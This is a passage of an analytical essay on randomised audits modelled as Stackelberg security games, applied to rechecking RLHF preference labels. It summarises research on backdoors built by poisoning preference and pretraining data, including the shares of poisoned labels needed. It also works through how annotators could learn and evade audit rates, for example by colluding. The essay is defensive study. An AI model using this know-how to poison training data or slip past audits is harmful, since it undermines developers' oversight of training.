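# Randomised audits under partial observation: how much an attacker must learn to exploit the pattern

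## What is a randomised audit, and what could an attacker learn about it?

A randomised audit is a check on a randomly chosen subset of work, records or people. Hospitals audit staff access to patient files, tax offices audit returns, and firms that train AI models on human judgements recheck some of the labels they collect. None of them can inspect everything. An audit, or recheck, is a second look at a sample, a label or an annotator (a person who supplies labels), and in the simplest models of auditing it reveals any corruption present. The defender allocates audits, and the attacker wants corrupted work to pass unaudited.

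Audits are randomised because an attacker can learn a fixed pattern and work around it. Suppose a defender can recheck 100 labels in every 1,000 and always takes the first 100. An attacker who works this out can corrupt any of the other 900 without risk. If the defender draws the 100 at random each time, every label has a 10% chance of being rechecked, so none is safe to corrupt. An and Tambe describe software built on this reasoning in *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview*. Police at Los Angeles airport began using one such system in 2007 to randomise road checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service began using another in 2009 to assign marshals to flights, partly because human schedulers are predictable.

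Game theorists have a standard model for specifying what an attacker must not know if randomised audits are to work.

### The security game

In a Stackelberg security game, the defender has *k* audits to spread over *n* targets. When the work is labelling, a target is a label or an annotator. A pure strategy is a list of everything the defender will audit on one occasion, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over such lists. The defender chooses this distribution, called the audit policy, and the draw is the single list sampled from it. A target's audit rate is the total probability of the lists that contain it. Some versions of the game restrict which lists are possible. In *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014), for instance, a human auditor may lack the expertise or authority to check certain targets.

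Each target has four payoffs, one for each player if the attacker strikes it and an audit follows, and one for each if no audit follows. Auditing a struck target raises the defender's payoff and lowers the attacker's. An attacker who strikes a target with audit rate *p* expects a payoff of *p* × (payoff if audited) + (1 − *p*) × (payoff if unaudited). This formula doesn't depend on the other targets, so the defender can plan using only the audit rates and draw up the lists later.

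*Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four targets and two audits. If the attacker strikes target 1 or 2, the defender gains 1 if that target is audited and loses 2 if it is not. For targets 3 and 4, the defender gains 2 or loses 1. The best audit rates are 2/3 each for targets 1 and 2, and 1/3 each for targets 3 and 4. At those rates, the defender's expected gain is 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 = 0 from an attack on target 1 and 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0 from an attack on target 3. All four targets are equally attractive to the attacker, and shifting audits towards one would make another more attractive. This is called a maximin policy because it gives the defender the best guaranteed result against the worst attack.

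That example is zero-sum: whatever the attacker gains, the defender loses. Label auditing often isn't. An annotator who clicks at random to save time gains a few minutes' pay, and the developer may lose a good deal more than that. Games of this wider kind are general-sum, and in them the order of moves starts to matter. "Stackelberg" refers to that order. The defender, as leader, commits to a policy; the attacker, as follower, observes the policy and then picks the best response. An and Tambe illustrate the leader's advantage with a payoff table (the leader's payoff comes first in each cell):

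| | Follower plays *c* | Follower plays *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays *a* | 3, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Leader plays *b* | 2, 0 | 4, 2 |

If both players move at once, the leader plays *a*, which gives it a higher payoff whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays *c*, so the leader gets 3. If the leader can commit to *b* in advance, the follower prefers *d* and the leader gets 4. The leader does better still by committing to an even coin toss between *a* and *b*. The follower then expects 0.5 from *c* and 1 from *d*, so it plays *d* and the leader averages 4.5. Being observed therefore does not always hurt the defender.

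*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) applies the model to auditing, motivated by the case of a hospital that checks its employees' access to health records. It adds a punishment *x*, which reduces the attacker's payoff from striking a target that is audited. The defender's payoff also falls by a fixed amount proportional to *x*, because heavy fines create a fearful workplace. A defender who cannot audit more often can sometimes achieve the same deterrence by raising the penalty.

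### Rates, rule and draw

"The attacker knows how we audit" could mean several things, and they differ a great deal in what they are worth.

The attacker may know the audit rates, such as 5% for one annotator's labels and 20% for another's. Or the attacker may know the selection rule, meaning the features that raise or lower a rate. For example, the defender might check more often when an annotator is new, an answer is very fast, or a label disagrees with a model's prediction. Someone who knows the rule can estimate the rate for an item that does not exist yet, and can design a corrupted item to have a low rate. Even a rough idea of the rule ("they mostly check new people") gives a rough idea of the rates. Finally, the attacker may know something about the draw, for example that label 417 is on today's list or that nobody will check Friday's batch.

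The rates and the rule are part of the policy, so information about them stays accurate for as long as the defender keeps that policy. Information about the draw is far more useful on the occasion it applies to, but worthless once the defender draws again. Leakage is any information about the rates, the rule or the draw that reaches the attacker before the attack.

The standard model assumes a Stackelberg attacker, who knows every audit rate exactly but sees nothing of the draw. Xu and colleagues observe that most models make this assumption, including those behind all the security systems deployed when they wrote. Learning the selection rule would not help this attacker, at least for existing items, because the rates already contain everything the rule would reveal.

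Randomising helps the defender only because the draw is hidden from the attacker. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) gives a short argument for this. If the attacker saw each list before striking, the defender's result would be the average of what each list achieves against an attacker who can see it. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so the defender would do at least as well by using the best single list every time. It is harder to determine how much the defender loses when the attacker has only partial information about the draw.

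Full knowledge of the rates is also an assumption, and some attackers will not have it. According to *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016), the Stackelberg solution suits attackers who can watch the defender's past actions. For attackers who do little surveillance, the better concept is a Nash equilibrium, in which each side plays a best response to the other. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) models an intermediate case, in which the attacker observes the policy with some probability. But the attacker in that model still learns either the whole policy or none of it, which does not fit an annotator who has worked out half a rule from experience.

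### Human feedback as a security game

In their preprint *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose treating the auditing of human feedback as a game of this type. The feedback is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which annotators compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The attacker chooses which data to corrupt to push the model as far as possible from its developer's written standards of behaviour. The defender, who can recheck only some of the data, commits to an audit policy in advance. Kim and colleagues contrast this approach with current defences such as outlier detection, gradient clipping (a cap on how much any example can move the model) and ad hoc manual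 review, none of which offers a principled way to allocate limited audits against an attacker who adapts.

They concede that no real attacker sees the full policy, but they think parts of it, "such as which samples or annotators tend to be rechecked", are often partially learnable, so they take the Stackelberg assumption as a conservative design principle. They cite no evidence that these parts are learnable. Their remark also concerns only the audit rates and the rule, not which samples the defender will recheck this week. A policy designed for an attacker who knows the rates and the rule has no built-in protection against one who knows this week's samples. Kim and colleagues do list randomised audits under partial observability among the open challenges.

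The proposal is a short paper in a conference track for new ideas, and it contains no solved game or experiment. It is not yet a usable policy for two reasons. First, the payoffs are unknown, and filling them in requires a causal estimate of how much harm each corrupted label would do to the trained model, under noise and possible collusion between annotators. Second, the textbook model assumes that the attacker strikes one target, but someone who poisons a dataset has to corrupt many labels at once. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* shows why the number of attacks matters. When the attacker can make only one attack, the defender's Stackelberg policy is usually also a Nash equilibrium policy, so a defender who is unsure whether the attacker is watching can often play it anyway. With several attacks, this is no longer true in many games.

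### How much poisoned data is enough

Kim and colleagues say that corrupting a fraction of a percent of the feedback, or a few hundred samples, is enough to shift a model, but the underlying experiments vary more than this summary suggests.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes the attack closest to that of a dishonest annotator. Its simulated annotator adds a secret trigger word to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. Poisoning 0.5% of the labels (212) reduced the reward model's accuracy at ranking safe answers above harmful ones from about 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, accuracy stayed normal. The backdoor carried over to the finished language model only when about 5% of the labels (roughly 2,100) were poisoned, or 3% when the attacker kept to one topic, such as murder.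 Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checks the labels.

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, studied an outsider who adds comparison pairs to a public dataset so that the model will praise or disparage some company or group. They added 3,500 pairs to one dataset (1% of its size) and 2,000 to another (4.6%), and put some of the planted answers into the earlier fine-tuning data as well. The attack succeeded in 18 of 24 cases. When the aim was praise, the model in most cases mentioned the target in nearly every answer. Disparagement was harder, and in five cases at most 3% of the answers were the kind the attacker wanted.

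The figure of a few hundred comes from a different kind of data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted 250 documents in the pretraining text of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They got a working backdoor every time, although the largest model read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. They also found that the absolute number of poisoned samples mattered in supervised fine-tuning, but did not test preference labels. For preference labels, the poisoned share of the data seems to matter more than the absolute number. Rando and Tramèr concluded this from their own experiments, and Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, report a theoretical result by Nika and colleagues that the number of injected pairs must grow in proportion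 to the dataset. Yang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified class of models, that an attacker must flip a minimum number of labels, which rises with how strongly the clean data push the model away from the attacker's goal.

Results conflict for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *SAFER* (2025) cites Pathmanathan and colleagues, who found that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to create a backdoor. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), poisoning 10% produced the unwanted behaviour only 30% of the time in one model and 7% in another, even though both models had learned to prefer the poisoned answer in nearly all the poisoned training pairs. Random corruption is weaker still. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had to flip 16% of labels at random for one reward model, and 33%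 for another, before the reward signal halved. When Wu flipped 30% but chose the closest comparisons, the signal almost vanished.

Based on these numbers, I think a purposeful attacker needs roughly 1% to 5% of the labels. A smaller share is enough to spoil a reward model, but changing the finished product sometimes takes more.

 

The concern applies only where outside preference labels enter training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that a dishonest annotator has nothing to corrupt when a model trains on rewards that can be checked automatically, such as whether a sum is correct.

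### A running example

For example, a defender might recheck an average of 10% of 1,000 preference labels, while an annotator wants 30 corrupted labels to pass. Those 30 labels are 3% of the set, the share at which Rando and Tramèr's single-topic attack reached the finished model.

If the defender rechecks each label independently with probability 10%, one corrupted label escapes with probability 0.9, and all 30 escape with probability 0.9^30, or about 4%. Drawing exactly 100 labels at random gives nearly the same figure. The audit works despite its low rate because the attacker must take the same risk 30 times. An annotator could submit at most six corrupted labels and still have a better than even chance that all of them pass.

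The 4% matters only if catching one label has consequences beyond that label. On average the defender catches three of the 30, and if the defender only corrects those three, the other 27 stay in the data and the attack remains almost fully effective. The example therefore assumes that after catching one label, the defender discards or rechecks everything the annotator supplied. This corresponds to the punishment in Blocki and colleagues' model.

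It also assumes that rechecking a corrupted label reveals the corruption, which is optimistic for preference labels. Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels in a widely used dataset only 56.1% of the time, so a disagreement between two labellers is weak evidence of dishonesty. If a recheck exposed a corrupted label only half the time, the effective rate would drop to 5% and the chance that all 30 corrupted labels escape detection would rise to 0.95^30, about 21%.

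An annotator who knows that every label has a 10% chance of being audited can't use that to choose which labels to corrupt, since all are equally risky. An annotator who has seen which labels were drawn for audit can put the 30 corrupted labels among the others and is certain to pass. The audit rate alone also doesn't determine the chance of being caught. If the defender rechecks all of this annotator's labels one time in ten and otherwise none of them, every label still has an audit rate of 10%, but all 30 corrupted labels escape 90% of the time.

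## How many observations does it take to learn the audit rates?

An annotator can estimate an audit rate by counting audits, but can count only those followed by something visible, such as feedback, docked pay or a returned batch of work. If the defender rechecks labels silently and never acts on the result, an honest annotator has the same experience at an audit rate of 1% as at 50%. If the defender reacts only to faults, annotators can't see the audits of correct labels.

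The arithmetic is simplest for an annotator who sees every audit. Each label is then one observation with two possible outcomes, audit or no audit.

### Estimating a single rate

The standard way to learn the probability of a yes-or-no event is Beta-Bernoulli updating. The annotator starts with a belief described by two numbers, *a* and *b*, which work like imaginary counts of audited and unaudited labels. After *n* labels with *k* audits, the counts become *a* + *k* and *b* + *n* − *k*, and the estimated audit rate is (*a* + *k*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*). Starting with *a* = *b* = 1 treats every rate as equally likely, so three audits in 50 labels give an estimate of 4/52, or 7.7%. An annotator who has heard that firms recheck about a tenth of labels might start with *a* = 2 and *b* = 18 and would get 5/70, or 7.1%. After a few hundred labels, the starting belief has little effect on the estimate.

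A run of labels without an audit also gives information about the audit rate. At an audit rate *p*, the chance that *n* labels in a row go unaudited is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 5% when *p* = 3/*n*. So after *n* labels without an audit, an annotator can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. That limit is about 10% after 30 labels and 1% after 300. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety staff use the same rule to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a trial.

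Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that, whatever the true audit rate, the share of audits observed in n labels misses it by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2*n*ε²). By this bound, an annotator needs 738 labels to come within five percentage points of the true rate with 95% confidence. That figure is pessimistic for audits because the bound also covers a rate of 50%, where counts fluctuate most. At a true rate of 10%, the normal approximation gives about 140 labels for the same precision, and about 3,500 for a precision of one point.

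### Telling two rates apart

An attacker rarely needs a precise rate. It is usually enough to know which of two groups of labels the defender checks less. Suppose an annotator suspects that quick answers attract more audits than slow ones. The number of labels needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.645 comes from using a one-sided 5% test, in which the annotator detects a difference when there is none at most one time in 20. The 0.842 comes from choosing 80% power, so the annotator detects a real difference four times in five. Medical researchers also plan studies this way. *The impact of a multifaceted intervention to reduce potentially inappropriate prescribing* calculated that 229 patients per group were needed to distinguish 30% from 20%.

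For audit rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives about 340 labels per group. For 2% and 18%, it gives about 40, although the approximation is rough here because the expected number of audits in the 2% group is below one. If the groups are equally large, auditing at 2% and 18% takes about as many audits as auditing everything at 10%. But the annotator needs far fewer labels to detect the pattern than at 5% and 10%, because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the rates. An annotator who doesn't know in advance which group is audited more needs a two-sided test, and the version of the formula in *Statistical primer* raises the figure for 5% and 10% from 340 to about 435.

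Learning the selection rule takes more data. An annotator who tests ten unrelated features at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Tightening each test to 0.5% removes most of that risk but raises the requirement from 340 to about 640 labels per group. Every label has all ten features, so the annotator can use the same labels for all ten tests, about 1,300 in total if each feature splits the work in half. Rules that combine features are harder to find. If the defender concentrates audits on quick answers by new annotators to medical questions, for example, few of any one person's labels will meet all three conditions.

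All these counts assume that the annotator sees every audit. If the defender reacts only when it finds a fault, the visible rate is the audit rate multiplied by the share of rechecks that end in disagreement. The table uses the same formula to give the number of labels needed per group for two such shares.

| Rates to tell apart | All audits visible | 44% visible | 5% visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 340 | 810 | 7,400 |
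| 2% and 18% | 40 | 100 | 960 |

The 5% column fits a careful worker on a task with clear answers. The 44% column fits preference labels, if auditors disagree with annotators as often as Wu's participants disagreed with existing labels. Ambiguity therefore hurts the defender both by making a failed recheck weaker evidence of dishonesty and by letting honest annotators see more of the audits.

An attacker could make every audit visible by submitting obvious errors on purpose. With audit rates of 5% and 10%, submitting 340 errors in each group would lead to about 51 catches. If the defender throws out an annotator's whole contribution after the first catch, as in the running example, the attacker would lose about 51 accounts to learn which group is safer. Honest work would give the attacker the same information without losing any accounts if the defender's feedback also reveals audits that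 find no error.

### Pooling observations

Annotators who collude can learn the audit rates faster by pooling their observations. Telling a 5% rate from a 10% rate takes 680 labels in total, which is seven days' work for one annotator at 100 labels a day, but less than a day's work for ten. Colluders can also learn things that none of them could learn alone. If the defender audits new annotators more than trusted ones, each annotator sees only one of the two rates at a time, and the quickest way to discover the difference is to ask someone in the other group.

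Pooling also matters when the defender selects whole annotators for audit rather than single labels. Each annotator then has either all or none of their day's work rechecked, which gives them one observation per day, however many labels they produced. Forty colluders can collect 40 observations in a day, which would take a lone worker 40 days.

People can combine observations to learn the audit rates only while the rates stay the same and apply to everyone in the pool. They may need very few observations when inspections follow a fixed schedule, as the example of Chilean vendors who learned their inspectors' schedules shows.

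### Watching first, then striking

Statistical tests have a fixed standard of proof. An attacker doesn't need one, and can simply act on the best guess so far. An, Kempe and colleagues (2012), in *Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, built a security game around such an attacker. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker has a prior belief about the audit policy, and the defender knows what it is.
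2. The defender commits to a policy, knowing also that the attacker will make τ observations.
3. The attacker sees τ independent draws from the policy, each one a complete list of what the defender protected that day, and updates the belief.
4. The attacker strikes the target that looks best under the updated belief.

The attacker's belief is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. If the attacker starts with no preference among the possible lists, the estimated probability of a list after τ observations is (times seen + 1) / (τ + number of possible lists). In one illustration, the defender can protect one of three targets at a time. In five observations, the attacker sees the targets protected two, two and one times. The estimates are 3/8, 3/8 and 2/8, so if the targets are equally valuable, the attacker strikes the third. *Game-Theoretic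 Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) includes a scenario with the same kind of learner, an intruder in a computer network who works out the defences from how often they appear.

More observations don't always help this attacker. In another three-target example by An, Kempe and colleagues, the first two targets are worth 1.3 each and the third is worth 1. With two observations, the attacker may see each of the first two protected once. It then estimates their coverage at 2/5 each and the third target's at 1/5. Attacking either of the first two looks worth 1.3 × 3/5 = 0.78, while attacking the third looks worth 1 × 4/5 = 0.80, so the attacker strikes the third. To guard against this, the defender's best policy protects the third target about 16% of the time. With three observations, no possible sequence makes the third target look best, so the defender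 can leave it unprotected and split all protection between the other two.

In an example with two targets, worth 1 and 0.99, the attacker does worse by watching longer. The defender's expected loss is 0.497 if the attacker makes one observation and 0.469 if the attacker makes two. After two observations, the attacker may have seen each target protected once. The attacker then believes the targets are equally protected and attacks the slightly more valuable one, which the defender exploits by protecting that target about 61% of the time. This strategy depends on knowing exactly how many observations the attacker makes (τ), and An, Kempe and colleagues warn that it could backfire badly if the estimate is slightly off.

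The table shows how much the defender lost, on average, by wrongly estimating the number of observations, compared with planning for the correct number. The averages come from 100 random games with five targets and one defensive resource, with rewards from 0 to 100 and penalties from −100 to 0.

| Observations the attacker made | Defender planned for 1 | Planned for 5 | Planned for 10 | Planned for full knowledge |
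|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 11.6 | 21.3 | 49.3 |
| 5 | 23.4 | 0 | 8.2 | 35.9 |
| 10 | 41.0 | 21.7 | 0 | 26.2 |

Overestimating the number of observations an attacker had made usually did less harm than underestimating it by the same amount. Planning for an attacker with full knowledge worked badly when the attacker had seen little, but when the attacker had made ten observations, it still worked better than planning for three or fewer.

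These figures probably exaggerate what a defender could gain in practice. The simulated attacker began by believing that the defender protected all five targets equally, and this belief carried the weight of 55 observations. Ten real observations therefore supplied only 10/65, or about 15%, of the evidence behind the final decision. The simulated defender knew about this belief and could plan around it, whereas a real defender would have to guess an annotator's starting belief. The defender's advantage shrank when the attacker started instead from the solution of a related zero-sum game, which someone could compute without knowing the defender's payoffs.

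### When a half-informed attacker does more harm

In general-sum games, an attacker who knows less does not necessarily do less damage, because the defender may be relying on the attacker to read the policy correctly.

In An and Tambe's payoff table, for example, the leader averages 4.5 by tossing an even coin between *a* and *b*. Against a follower who knows the policy exactly, the leader can do slightly better by playing *a* two-thirds of the time. The follower is then indifferent between *c* and *d*, and the leader averages 4.67 if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. But if the follower has to estimate the policy from 30 past moves, *a* will turn up more than 20 times in about 43% of samples. In those cases the follower will wrongly prefer *c* and the leader's expected payoff will be only 2.67, which lowers the leader's overall average to about 3.8. With the even coin, the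 follower makes this mistake only 2% of the time, and the leader still averages about 4.46.

Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, proved that this fragility is common. Their theorem covers games in which the leader has two options, the best policy is random, and the leader's payoff jumps at the point where the follower switches response. The loss doesn't fade as the follower collects more observations, because a policy on the boundary appears to be on the wrong side about half the time. Their remedy is to move the policy back from the boundary, as the even coin does, by a smaller distance when the follower has seen more. The shortfall from the ideal payoff then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of observations. In simulated security games with five targets, policies adjusted this way beat the unadjusted ones on average,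 even when *N* was very large.

Zero-sum games don't have this problem, because any mistake by the attacker benefits the defender. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014) showed that planning for a fully informed attacker is almost optimal there against one who has made a reasonable number of observations. Label auditing often isn't zero-sum. If honest work is only barely worthwhile for a lazy annotator, slightly underestimating the audit rate will make cheating look better, so the defender should leave some margin.

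### What it costs to watch

The 2012 model fixes the number of observations in advance, but real attackers can stop whenever they have seen enough. In *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution* (2013), An, Brown and colleagues charged the attacker a fixed cost λ for each observation. Kim and colleagues cite this paper as the earlier work on audits that an attacker can partly observe.

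After each observation, the attacker compares the expected payoff from striking the best-looking target now with the expected payoff from watching once more and then choosing again. An, Brown and colleagues solve this problem by working backwards from a point at which another observation can no longer be worth its cost. Such a point always exists because each observation changes the attacker's belief less than the one before, while its cost, λ, stays the same. If the attacker starts with no preference among the lists, they strike at the latest when the number of observations exceeds *M*/λ − *L* − 1. Here *M* is the largest difference, over all targets, between the attacker's payoffs for success and failure, and *L* is the number of possible lists. With *M* = 14, λ = 0.4 and five lists, this threshold is 29, so the attacker strikes after at most 30 observations.

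In 20 random games per test, with payoffs between −10 and 10, a defender who allowed for the attacker's stopping decision did better than one who assumed a fixed number of observations, who in turn did better than one who assumed the attacker had full knowledge. The order stayed the same when the defender overestimated λ by up to 0.2 and so expected too little surveillance. But the simulated attackers behaved exactly as the first defender's model predicted, so the ranking partly reflects which defender had the right model. The method handles only small problems. The exact algorithms could not reach 20 possible lists, and the fastest approximation reached 28. A defender who picks 100 labels out of 1,000 has about 10^139 possible lists, and would have to sort the labels into a few classes before using the method.

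The most important number for human feedback is λ, the cost of each observation. An, Brown and colleagues had terrorists in mind, who risk arrest each time they drive past a checkpoint, whereas an annotator watches audits while doing paid work. If feedback makes the audits visible, observing costs the annotator nothing and may even earn money, and the main reason to stop watching is that the project will end. An, Kempe and colleagues note that at zero cost the attacker would keep watching indefinitely and learn the policy completely, which is the case of the Stackelberg attacker. Silent audits raise λ, because the attacker then has to risk an account to learn anything.

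### Seeing only part of the policy

Both models let the attacker see the whole list at each observation, like someone who drives past every entrance to an airport. But annotators see only what happens to their own labels and perhaps to those of a few colleagues. *Security Games with Partial Surveillance* (Zhang and Luo, 2014) is closer to this situation. Its attacker chooses which targets to watch, weighing each target's attractiveness against the cost of observing it. The attacker learns the exact audit rate of every watched target but only the combined rate of the rest.

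Suppose a defender audits one of four batches each day, and an attacker has found that batches A and B have rates of 40% and 30%. The remaining 30% is split between C and D, so either could have any rate from 0% to 30%. The attacker calculates a range of expected payoffs for each of these two batches, then reduces each range to a single figure that depends on how ambiguous the information is. Zhang and Luo report that the attacker does better as it watches more targets, while the defender's result approaches the one under full knowledge. Their two-page abstract gives no figures for how quickly this happens.

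None of these models describes an annotator well. Zhang and Luo's attacker sees few targets but knows their rates perfectly, while the attackers in the two earlier models see every target but only a limited number of times. An annotator sees a small part of the work a limited number of times. Both earlier papers leave that combination to future research.

An observer may never see some parts of a policy. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025) acknowledges that surveillance would probably not reveal its defender's policy, because many of the situations the policy covers arise only during a real attack. An audit rule that takes effect only after a suspicious burst of labels would be hidden in the same way. But the paper also notes that an attacker who knows the defender's algorithm may be able to compute the policy without watching anything.

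## What does an attacker gain by knowing the audit rates?

Knowing the audit rates helps an attacker only if the rates make some targets a better choice than others. In the running example, every label has a 10% audit rate, so the chance that all 30 corrupted labels escape audit is about 4% wherever the annotator puts them.

Now suppose the defender rechecks half of the labels at 2% and the other half at 18%, although labels in both halves are equally valuable to the attacker. The defender still does about 100 rechecks. But an annotator who knows the rates puts all 30 corrupted labels in the first half, where the chance that none is rechecked is 0.98^30, or about 55%. This annotator could submit up to 34 corrupted labels and still have a better than even chance that none is rechecked, compared with six when every rate is 10%.

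An attacker who doesn't know which half is safer can still get half of that advantage. An annotator might suspect that response time affects auditing but not know whether quick or slow answers are audited more. The annotator can choose a half by coin toss and put all 30 labels in it. The chance of escape is 55% if the guess is right and 0.82^30, about 0.3%, if it is wrong, which averages 27%.

| What the annotator knows | All labels at 10% | Half at 2%, half at 18% |
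|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 4% |
| Which labels share a rate, but not which half is safer | 4% | 27% |
| Every audit rate | 4% | 55% |

If every audit is visible, about 40 labels from each half are usually enough to move an annotator from the second row to the third.

### Rates that are safe to reveal

Unequal rates are not a mistake in themselves, because some labels are worth more to an attacker than others. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* gives a formula for matching rates to values when any audit can cover any single target:

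audit rate = (attacker's payoff if unaudited − *E*) / (attacker's payoff if unaudited − attacker's payoff if audited)

Here *E* is the most the attacker can expect to gain from any target. The defender lowers *E* until the audit rates add up to the number of audits available, and skips any target that would earn the attacker less than *E* even without an audit. The attacker's expected gain from every audited target is then exactly *E*.

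By this formula, if labels in the second half were worth about 20% more than those in the first, rates of 2% and 18% would be right against an attacker who strikes one label and gets nothing if caught. According to the same paper, when targets are interchangeable for both players, the defender should audit them all at the same rate, even if the attacker can strike several at once. The 2% and 18% policy is exploitable because its rates don't match the labels' values. Kim and colleagues suggest directing audits towards the data points that most influence the trained model. That would also produce unequal rates, and an attacker who knew them could exploit any error in the defender's estimates of influence.

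The four-target game from Xu and colleagues shows what a defender loses by ignoring the targets' values. Its maximin policy guarantees the defender an expected result of 0. Auditing all four targets at 1/2 would give −0.5 for an attack on target 1 or 2 and +0.5 for an attack on target 3 or 4. This also averages 0 against an attacker who chooses at random, but an attacker who knows the rates would choose target 1 or 2, leaving the defender with −0.5.

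If the audit rates leak, a maximin policy keeps its guaranteed value, because the defender chose it by assuming the most damaging attack. An attacker who learns the rates can at most carry out that attack. *Where to Hide the Traps* (2026), a paper on hidden checks in delegated quantum computing, states the general result that publicly committing to a policy in a zero-sum game does not change the value a player can guarantee.

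The attacker may still gain from learning the audit rates, because a badly informed attacker can do worse than the defender's guarantee allows. Muthukumar and Sahai give a zero-sum example in which the leader's best guaranteed payoff is 0.5. A follower who sees one past move and assumes the leader always plays it makes enough mistakes that the leader averages 0.75. With ten observations the leader averages about 0.59, and the surplus over 0.5 then shrinks exponentially. Learning the rates of a maximin policy lets the attacker remove this surplus, but not push the leader's average payoff below the guarantee.

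### Lazy defenders and diligent attackers

A defender who knows how little the attacker has seen could try to increase the surplus by choosing a policy that the attacker is likely to misread. In *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia ask how much a defender loses by not doing this. They compare two zero-sum "worlds" with payoffs between −1 and 1. In both, the attacker sees *k* independent draws and treats the observed frequencies as the true audit rates.

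- In world 1, the defender is "lazy" and plans for an attacker who knows every rate, although the attacker has seen only *k* draws.
- In world 2, the defender somehow knows *k* and plays the best policy against an attacker with exactly that many observations.

Their Lemma 1 puts the defender's results in order:

world 2 ≥ world 1 ≥ the maximin policy against an attacker who knows every rate

The first inequality holds because the world 2 policy is defined as the best one against an attacker with *k* observations. The second holds because an attacker who misjudges a maximin policy may strike a target other than the best one, and in a zero-sum game that mistake benefits the defender.

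Theorem 1 shows that the two ends of this chain move together as *k* grows. Suppose the defender has *m* audits per draw and each can cover up to *d* targets. The proof has four steps:

1. The frequencies in the attacker's sample themselves describe an audit policy, and the attacker strikes the best target against it. If those were the real rates, the defender could get no more than the maximin value, because no policy does better against an attacker who knows it.
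2. The real rates differ from the observed ones. If the real rate of the struck target is at most ε higher than it looked, the defender gets at most 2ε more than the maximin value, because payoffs span a range of 2.
3. In *k* draws the attacker can see at most *mdk* different targets audited. Among the *mdk* + 1 targets that are worth most when unaudited, at least one therefore looks completely safe, and the attacker has no reason to strike anything worth less. Only *mdk* + 1 rates matter, however many targets there are.
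4. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that any of these rates looks more than ε too low is at most 1/(*mdk* + 1) when ε = √(ln(*mdk* + 1)/*k*). If that happens, the defender gains at most 2.

Adding the pieces gives a limit on how much better the defender does in world 2 than in world 1:

gap ≤ 2√(ln(*mdk* + 1)/*k*) + 2/(*mdk* + 1)

The gap is therefore of order √(ln(*mdk*)/*k*). When each audit covers one label, *d* = 1, and the formula gives these limits:

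| Draws the attacker has seen | 10 audits per draw | 100 audits per draw |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

These limits are loose. A gap of 0.53 is more than a quarter of the distance between the worst possible payoff and the best. One observation is a complete list of what the defender audited in one draw, so at one draw a day the attacker would need 27 years to make 10,000 observations. The theorem doesn't show whether laziness hurts the defender a little or a lot against an attacker who has watched for a few months, because the limit is high and the real gap may be far below it. It does show that the limit falls roughly as 1/√*k*, barely rises with the number of audits and doesn't depend on the number of targets.

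The theorem also allows losses as large as those An and colleagues measured in 2012. On a scale from −1 to 1, planning for an attacker with full knowledge lowered the simulated defenders' payoffs by 0.49 when the attacker had made one observation and by 0.26 when the attacker had made ten. Blum and colleagues reconcile the two papers by noting that the simulated games were not zero-sum. But with one audit and ten observations, their limit on the loss is 1.16, so the theorem doesn't rule out losses of that size in zero-sum games either.

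A defender worried about leaks can rely on Lemma 1 alone, because it guarantees the maximin value for every *k* with no error term. Theorem 1 concerns only the extra payoff that a defender misses by not exploiting an attacker's ignorance. The exact policy can be very hard to compute when an audit must cover a fixed group of targets, but the defender can use an approximate one. A policy that guarantees within α of the maximin value adds at most α to the limit.

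### How much a bluff can win

Blum and colleagues also prove that the extra payoff sometimes exists. Their Theorem 2 uses a game with two equal groups of targets and enough audits to cover one whole group per draw. In the first group, the defender gains 1 if a struck target is audited and loses 1 if it is not. In the second group, the stakes are close to zero. Against an attacker who knows the rates, the defender tosses a fair coin to decide which group to audit and gets an expected payoff of 0.

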